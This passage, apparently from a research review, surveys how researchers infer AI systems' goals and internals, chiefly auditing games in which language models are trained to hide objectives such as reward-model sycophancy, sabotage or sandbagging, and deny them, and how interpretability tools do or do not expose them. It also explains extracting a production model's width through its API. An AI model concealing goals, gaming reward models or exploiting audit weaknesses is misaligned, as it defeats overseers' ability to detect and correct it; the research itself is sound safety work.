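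Brown and Young trained 298 agents, small neural networks that learned by trial and error to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others then trained on a second object for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then gave the agents choices they had never faced in training by putting two objects in each maze. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Each agent attempted each pair 100 times.

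These choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in the training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a separate score for each agent, then assumed the agents were Boltzmann-rational, using these scores in place of long-run values. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it preferred in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

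That figure requires watching the agent choose. Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that uses only the agent's training history. It represents the agent by ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. If the numbers start at zero and the agent trains fully on one goal without a distractor, the value of another object is

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi'^{\mathsf T}K\phi}{\phi^{\mathsf T}K\phi}.$$

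Here φ lists the colour and shape of the training goal, and φ′ lists those of the other object. The matrix K describes how much training on one feature affects the value of another, and a smaller τ means that training makes the agent pursue its goal more reliably. With the K that Brown and Young fitted, an agent trained on red crosses should value a blue cross about 63 per cent as much as a red cross, and a red diamond about 29 per cent as much. The real agents' choices also tended to depend more on shape than on colour. Training on a second goal changes the ten numbers only as far as the new goal requires, so the old goal keeps some of its value, as Brown and Young also saw in the real agents.

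The method has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all the agents. On the agents used to fit those parameters, it predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs when Brown and Young counted the option of reaching neither object, and in 79.03 per cent when they left that option out. To test the method on new agents, they measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, which is 0 for perfect predictions. The divergence was 0.153 for agents left out of the fitting, 0.151 for the full set, and 0.368 for a guess that all three outcomes were equally likely. The method predicted the new agents' choices almost as well as those of the full set, so its parameters capture something general about training.

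The method also worked on a new kind of training. With parameters fitted only to agents that had one goal, its error on agents with two was 0.185, about half that of guessing. Scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices had a lower error, 0.092 on the full set, so the method misses part of what determines an agent's preferences. Reversing the order of training changed some agents' preferences considerably, but a version of the method that ignored the order did almost as well overall, so the method may be missing some effects of order. Some of the remaining error may also be chance, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history.

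### How access and assumptions affected the results

More access did not by itself lead to more success. Jonas and Kording could see and alter everything in their chip, but they started without a hypothesis about its structure and learned only scattered facts. Han and colleagues saw only part of each network and changed nothing in it, yet they usually identified the right architecture. They had the advantage of knowing it was one of six candidates. Nobody has such a list for the brain, and the method picks a candidate even if the right one is not on the list.

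The belief-state experiments were the most successful, but they also relied on the most assumptions. Shai and colleagues used the true hidden process to calculate the belief for every input, then trained a probe to find it. They confirmed a precise prediction, which was difficult because the predicted structure was a fractal. An observer who didn't know the process couldn't have calculated the beliefs needed to train the probe.

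*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests the role of assumptions more directly, using a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit the researchers knew. A language model guided a search for models of the fish's neural activity. The search found models that were very accurate on ordinary test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they relied on statistical shortcuts. With prior information about the circuit's structure, the search could recover the mechanism.

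In the maze experiments, by contrast, Brown and Young knew how they had trained each agent but not how it represented its goals, so they could check their predictions only against behaviour. Negating both the values and the planner would leave the predictions unchanged, so the predictions' success doesn't show what the agents' values were. It does show that a simple assumption about rationality can be good enough to predict new choices, even though the theorems can't justify it.

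### From small systems to language models

The belief-state results have the best evidence of carrying over to larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by a hidden Markov model, and did no further training. They used 40 such processes, including 30 designed for the study that the language models are unlikely to have been trained on. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the activations with the appropriate belief left the predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated belief made them much worse.

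Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often a language model forms such beliefs. The models' predictions were also imperfect. The largest model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a rule based only on the last three to five letters, though its activations contained more information than its predictions used.

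Strings of letters are very different from ordinary text, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used one language model to write text while a hidden process steered it among eight states, then trained a second model on that text. A linear fit recovered beliefs about the current state from the second model's activations. But its R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the same eight states without learning how one follows another. Most of the apparent belief could therefore come from recognizing the current state in the text, without knowing how one state follows another.

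Nobody knows the hidden process behind real text, so researchers can't calculate the beliefs that a probe should find. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief about natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model would have to compress it, and their theory doesn't yet predict what the model would keep. Brown and Young's method similarly needs a list of the features that an agent might come to value, which is easy to write down for coloured shapes in a maze and much harder for a language model.

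## Experiments on language models trained to have a hidden goal

Nobody can list in advance everything a language model might have come to value, but researchers can train a chosen goal into a model and ask someone else to find it. They call this an auditing game. Because they know the goal, they can check every guess. They can also vary what investigators may use, such as conversation with the model, its activations or its training data, and see how much each helps.

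### One motivation behind dozens of habits

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target, a variant of Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5, put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an investigator has to uncover the single motivation behind all of these habits to win the game.

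The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* calls that motivation reward model sycophancy. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and a sycophantic model does whatever it expects the reward model to score highly. Marks and colleagues also trained the target to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the target without knowing its objective, and three found it.

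With three successes in four attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. If one team had less access than the others and only one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the same team even if access made no difference.

The game is hard to repeat with people, because nobody can play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave the game to an automated investigator, a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and inspect its activations. A single investigator won 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Bricken and colleagues ran many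 investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. They had developed the investigator on this game, so it might do worse on other models.

### Behaviour, training data and activations

In one run, the automated investigator used the target's activations to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Bricken and colleagues found that the tools for examining activations and the search of the training data were both key to winning.

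The two kinds of evidence were hard to separate, because the internal tools had mostly worked by helping investigators trace the odd habits to the data that taught them. Anthropic points out that such data may be very rare or absent in a real case, so its researchers repeated the game without the training data. Investigators that could talk to the target and use older internal tools found the motivation less than 3 per cent of the time. With a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, they found it 12 to 15 per cent of the time.

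Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the tool works. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and the other turns the text back into a vector ĥ(z). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

$$\| h - \hat h(z) \|^2 .$$

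A text that preserves more of the information in h allows a better reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the copies on summaries of ordinary text, but the explanations still contain invented details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by having a monitor model choose between the true account of an activation and an alternative. When the alternative described a different activation, the monitor chose the true account in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the monitor chose correctly only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

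Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on all their tests improved early in training, but that longer training could worsen it on some auditing tests. An explanation can become better for reconstructing an activation without becoming better for finding a hidden goal. Anthropic recommends reading the explanations for their themes and checking them by independent methods.

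In this game, investigators could infer the model's habits from its behaviour, but almost never its motivation. They could find the motivation from activations without the training data, but most attempts failed. The 12 to 15 per cent is close to the 13 per cent that a single investigator had achieved with the data, but the two figures come from different set-ups, so they don't show that the tool can replace the data.

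### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

All of these results concern one target. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model praises everything that Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

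The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and used two methods to train each behaviour into it. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaved this way. They then trained every model not to confess to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Before this step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9 per cent, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

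To check that the behaviours were present, each AuditBench model was tested in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more often than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later applied a stricter test to 13 of the models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. An investigator who failed to find the documented behaviour in one of the other six may have been studying a model that didn't clearly have it.

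The investigator in AuditBench was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if a classifier judged that any of them captured the hidden behaviour. Each set of tools was tested 16 times per target, for a total of 896 runs per set.

Three of the tools change how the target produces text but don't examine its internals. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and the target continues. In persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the target continues plain text outside a conversation.

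| Tool added to conversation | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Conversation | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | Control over the text that the model continues | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing varied prompts | As above | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling, with a second model writing varied prompts | As above | 53.2% |
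| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | As above | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the target's activations as it answers, was the worst of the five internal tools. Among models with weaker concealment, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the document-trained models and left it at about 34 per cent for the conversation-trained ones. Among models with stronger concealment, the rate fell by between 3 and 4 percentage points for both groups. The four groups are the same size, so over the whole collection, investigators with internal tools did about as well as those who only asked questions.

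Some large differences don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 by prefilling with varied prompts.

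None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Using persona sampling with varied prompts, the investigator found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who worked at Anthropic, and from this the investigator learned whom to impersonate.

### Why internal tools often failed to help

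The investigator sometimes failed even when a tool produced the right evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that wrote programs to give the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with their microprocessor, because complete data didn't supply the hypothesis they needed to test.

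Tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a second model wrote the prompts, much of the improvement came from ensuring that the tool was used. These success rates therefore reflect how well one particular investigator used each tool, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same activations.

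In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction, or the user's gender. A model hiding the user's gender, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing that the user was one. The researchers told a smaller model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for and gave it the output of one tool at a time.

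Prefilling and persona sampling worked best, succeeding over 90 per cent of the time for the instruction and the gender. Prefilling means starting the target's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and letting the target finish the sentence. Internal tools did better than the target's answers alone but worse than these two methods. Cywiński and colleagues' explanation is that a model can refuse a question about its secret without using the secret. If the model isn't using the secret at that moment, its activations may not contain it. Seeing all of a model's activations during one conversation therefore gives only partial access to what the model can do.

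Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which questioning models with only black-box access was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Whether planted goals are easier to find

The main objection to all these experiments is that the researchers trained the goal into the model deliberately, usually by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a narrow set of examples. Fine-tuning may leave traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not.

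Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give good evidence for the objection. They ran 33 fine-tuned models and their original versions on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "Culinary". For a model trained to love cats, adding the difference to the activations produced a line about "cat coffee" in response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

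An automated investigator that saw these differences, and could send five prompts to both versions of the model, broadly identified the purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An investigator without the differences did so for 39 per cent, with fifty prompts. AuditBench found the reverse. One likely reason is that Minder and colleagues compared each model's activations with those of its earlier version, which none of AuditBench's internal tools did.

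Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. In two of them, performance on ordinary text improved, so the bias towards the fine-tuning subject had been hurting them there.

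Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Success on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence that the same methods would find a goal that emerged over the whole of a model's training. Cywiński and colleagues saw the effect of narrow training in an earlier draft, where they had trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations and the internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

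Their remedy was to add ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret. The internal tools still helped in most settings, so they could detect more than the traces. Minder and colleagues tried the same remedy, and when they mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, no investigator averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, where 1 means finding nothing. The added text also weakened what some models learned, so a planted goal can become harder to detect because the model has learned it less well.

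In AuditBench, internal tools helped most with models trained only on documents about the behaviour, and made little difference with models whose training was half ordinary conversation. Diluting the training data in this way may explain part of the gap, but the two groups also learned from different kinds of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dilution.

A more direct test is to try the tools on behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' ordinary answers for unexpected behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake. They then edited the prompts and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. Another language model read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder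 or a sparse autoencoder, chosen because each had helped in auditing games on fine-tuned models. None of these tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone.

This result is consistent with the objection but doesn't establish it, because the task changed along with the models. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what caused a behaviour. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see, but almost never described a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours were fairly simple, and that more sophisticated ones might have clearer representations. They still regard the failure as discouraging for harder cases, where nobody can check the answer.

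At least one success involved a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the natural language autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This case shows that such a tool can supply a useful hypothesis, but not how often it does.

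*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a more natural test case, Chinese language models whose developers trained them to censor certain subjects. These models withhold information for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and an investigator can check the facts elsewhere.

Investigators in these games also usually know that there is something to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would raise a false alarm.

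### What a winning answer contains

An investigator wins by giving a description that matches the one the researchers wrote when they trained the model. This description can be enough to warn people about the model, but it gives less information than separate accounts of the model's beliefs, preferences and planner.

One AuditBench behaviour is to defer to users even when they are wrong. Suppose a user claims that 17 × 6 is 112 and the model agrees. The model may represent the right answer, 102, but put agreement ahead of accuracy, which would be an unusual preference. Or the user's claim may have changed the answer it represents, so that it reports what it computed, which would be an unusual way of forming beliefs. The classifier would mark the guess "defers to users" correct in both cases, because it compares descriptions and doesn't test how the model produces the behaviour. The ambiguity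 between rewards and planners therefore remains.

In the game that Marks and colleagues devised, an observer has more to infer, because reward model sycophancy combines a preference for high scores with beliefs about what earns them. But a model that had only learned dozens of separate habits could also put chocolate into recipes and ask for tips. To distinguish the two, an observer could tell the model about a flaw in reward models that was absent from its training, such as a tendency to score rhyming answers too highly. Only a model that pursues high scores should then start to rhyme.

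## Measurements of deployed language models through their interfaces

Unlike the targets of auditing games, commercial language models have no known answers against which to check findings, and outsiders usually can't inspect their activations. Outsiders can send a model text and read its replies, and some interfaces also return probabilities for possible next tokens. With this kind of access, researchers have measured one internal dimension of several commercial models exactly. They have also fitted utility functions to models' choices but disagree about what those utilities describe.

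### Why output scores reveal a model's width

The layers of a language model turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The final layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which is a fixed weighted sum of those h numbers. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities, with

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

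Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. If the hidden state is (a, b), the model scores "dry" as a, "damp" as b, "soil" as a + b, "water" as 2a − b and "wait" as b − a. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Hidden state | dry | damp | soil | water | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

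The third row of scores is the second minus the first. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two rows, because its hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table therefore has rank 2 however many prompts the observer tries, whereas five unrelated lists of five scores would normally have rank 5. An observer who saw only the scores could learn the width of the hidden state by counting the independent rows.

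The observer can't learn which two numbers the model stores. A model that stored a + b and b, and subtracted one from the other to score "dry", would give the same scores. The observer learns slightly less from probabilities than from scores, because adding a constant to all five scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting each row's mean removes the constant and leaves the rank in this example at 2.

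### Widths of commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this reasoning to real models, whose vocabularies are much larger than their widths. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, scores 32,000 tokens from 4,096 hidden numbers. The rank of the score table is at most the width, and equals it if the prompts make the hidden state vary in every direction and the final layer uses all those directions. Because computers round numbers, the researchers estimated the rank by sorting the singular values by size and finding the largest ratio between neighbours, which marks where real variation gives way to rounding error.

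They first tested the method on open models with known widths:

| Model | Known width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's hidden states effectively vary in only 757 directions. The method counts the directions a model uses, which may be fewer than its designers provided.

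With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, but asked them not to publish the widths of the other two models, which were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the final-layer weights of ada and babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates. With the coordinates chosen to best match the true weights, the typical error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, the weights of an untrained model differed from the real ones by about 0.02. For ada, the unknown change of coordinates is a matrix with more than a million entries. They proved that outputs can't determine the final layer of a standard transformer exactly, which is the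 same kind of limit that Kalman found for linear systems. They did not recover any earlier layers and saw no obvious way to extend the method to them, because those layers are nonlinear.

This measurement relied on detailed information about token probabilities that the interfaces offered at the time. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the measurement or make it more expensive.

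A provider could also change the model so that the measurement gives a wrong answer. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding extra directions to its final layer and feeding them faint random noise. They also describe splitting the final layer in two with a nonlinear step between the halves, so that the width no longer limits the rank in the same way. In both cases the observer would calculate the rank correctly but draw a false conclusion from it, because the model wouldn't have the assumed design.

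Even a correctly measured width can exceed the number of values needed to specify a hidden state. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model always put (a, b) on a circle of radius 1. The score table would still have rank 2, but one angle would determine all five scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) makes this distinction for real models, where a narrow nonlinear layer can confine the hidden states to a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it.

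### Low rank across whole continuations

The width limits the scores for one next token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied how a prompt affects the scores throughout the text that follows. They built tables with a row for each prompt h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. The entry is the score of z after the prompt and the continuation, with the mean over the vocabulary Σ subtracted:

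$$L(z \mid h \circ f) = \log P(z \mid h \circ f) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z' \in \Sigma} \log P(z' \mid h \circ f).$$

The table resembles a Hankel matrix, with prompts (pasts) as rows and continuations (futures) as columns. A narrow final layer doesn't guarantee that the table has low rank. For example, a model of width 1 could have a single hidden number that is 1 when the prompt and continuation have the same position in their lists, and 0 otherwise. With a hundred prompts and a hundred continuations, no row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 100.

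Golowich and colleagues used five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of OLMo, a Llama, a Gemma, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They took prompts and continuations from different passages of encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages. The largest tables had about five billion scores, covering about 10,000 prompts, 10,000 continuations and the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

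None of these tables had an exact low rank. Instead, the singular values shrank gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536, and it was slightly above one half for most of the tables. One half is an important threshold. If we keep only the r largest patterns in a table, the squared error is proportional to

$$\sum_{i>r} i^{-2\alpha},$$

which stays finite as the table grows if α is above one half. A fixed number of patterns then gives the same relative accuracy for a table of any size. If α is below one half, the number of patterns has to grow in proportion to the table. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, and low-rank structure appeared early in its training.

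An exponent of 0.536 is barely above the threshold, though. The paper's bound on the relative error shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving it takes more than 200 million times as many patterns. Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted exponent tended to fall slightly as they enlarged the tables. They expect the same power law to hold for all plausible prompts, but this is an extrapolation, and a small further fall in the exponent would undermine it.

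Their other measure of error, which is easier to interpret, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each table's next-token predictions and those of its approximations of rank 5 to 500. The divergence fell steadily as the rank increased, and the curve looked much the same for tables with up to sixteen times fewer entries.

If the table has approximately low rank, an observer should be able to write one prompt's row as a weighted sum of other rows and use the weights to predict how the model would continue that prompt. Golowich and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts from encyclopedia articles. They used regression to find each target's weights on 40,000 other prompts. This step required the model's scores for the target after many sample continuations. They then generated 15 new tokens by combining the model's scores for the 40,000 prompts, without querying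 the model on the target again.

Across 250 such continuations, the combined scores matched the model's own predictions better than an earlier version of the model did, and better than the model itself did when it could see only the last five tokens. Weights based only on the next token after each prompt worked well for the first generated token but much worse for later ones. When the researchers scrambled the tokens of the 40,000 prompts and the sample continuations into nonsense, the method's errors grew, but it still beat all these alternatives. The relations between prompts therefore apply to continuations very different from those used to find them.

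The same paper proves that a model's tables have rank at most d exactly when some machine with d state variables produces the same text with the same probabilities. At each step, the machine multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and a linear layer and a softmax then turn the state into probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence with an algorithm that learns an approximation of such a machine by querying the scores after any text it chooses. The number of queries is polynomial in d, the vocabulary size and the text length. Learning the machine from samples of text alone is infeasible in the worst case, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

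The theorem requires an exact rank, which real models don't have. It also doesn't imply that a language model contains such a machine. Mamba and the transformers process text differently, yet their tables have similar structure. The low rank is a property of the mapping from text to probabilities, and several mechanisms can implement that mapping.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Researchers can also look for preferences that explain how a model chooses between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025), using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked the model which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. There are 124,750 possible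 pairs, so an algorithm chose which to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Phi(t), \qquad t = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}} .$$

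Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84 per cent. In this model, as in Boltzmann rationality, mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility grows.

Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models, measuring scale by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Larger models chose more decisively and more consistently across versions of the same question, which the researchers treat as a sign of complete preferences. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The rate was below 1 per cent for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

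The utilities had some success beyond the original questions. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. But a model that understands questions better will probably also answer more consistently, whether or not it has stronger values, so the trend with scale could reflect either better understanding or stronger values.

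The most disputed result concerns human lives. For each country X, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N people with the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X .$$

These curves imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Because the logarithm flattens quickly, a moderate preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.3 for both countries, b is 0.69 higher for one, and every variance is 0.5. The exchange rate is then e^(0.69/0.3), or about ten to one, although the model would choose one life in the favoured country over one in the other only about 75 per cent of the time.

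### How the question changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long excerpts of software code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Every version still forced the model to choose one of two outcomes.

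In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability with other formats. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, significantly changed every model's responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114.

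In another experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. So did either asking for reasons first or changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. These last two effects are weaker evidence of instability, because a model may judge a letter differently after reasoning about it, and a manager and an applicant could reasonably want different things from a letter.

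Khan and colleagues also replied directly to the result about lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely constructs such preferences. (They averaged ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates.)

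A habit of picking the first option doesn't easily explain the original result, because both groups presented each pair in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues studied this habit separately. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they changed the amount to $10,000, it consistently chose the money, and at $1,000 it consistently chose the car. They interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose, and counting such answers as ties made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices considerably better. If this interpretation is right, a model that was indifferent between countries would have produced ties in the forced choices too.

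GPT-4o may have a consistent leaning that affects its answer only when it can't choose a neutral option. Or training may have taught it to give the neutral answer about human lives whenever one is available, whatever it would otherwise choose. An experimenter could learn more by keeping the neutral option and making the numbers unequal, such as ten lives in one country against eleven in another. A model that valued all lives equally would pick the eleven. Until someone explains why the neutral option changes the answers, the forced-choice utilities are poor predictors of what the model will do when it can decline to choose.

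Newer studies have applied the same method to different material. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that, on new sets of outcomes, more capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. It also describes less encouraging results from other 2026 studies. In one, the preferences revealed by models' choices were only moderately coherent. In another, models stated nearly identical values but often behaved differently. According to the paper, some supposed tests of revealed preference only describe a hypothetical case, which the model has no reason to treat as a real choice.

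*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with 136 to 168 outcomes in each subject area, presented every sampled pair in both orders, and held out 5 per cent of the pairs for testing. It also checked that saving more members of the same group had a higher fitted utility. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) extended this kind of check to seven-level ladders of outcomes. It compared each level with the same 30 statements to see whether the model's preferences followed the order of the ladder.

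Researchers still use the fitted utilities to compare versions of a model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) gives every outcome the same variance, fits the means to 12,500 comparisons of 500 items, and summarizes the result as a decisiveness score from 0 (complete ambivalence) to 1. A high score means a model's choices are consistent, but it doesn't indicate whether they would stay the same in another format.

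### A fact about the mechanism and a summary of choices

A recovered width and a fitted utility are both inferred from outputs, but the width supports a stronger conclusion because the observer knows more about the design. If a linear final layer produces the scores, a table of those scores with rank 1,024 can't come from a model with a width of 1,000. The width is part of the mechanism, and OpenAI could look it up to confirm the recovered value.

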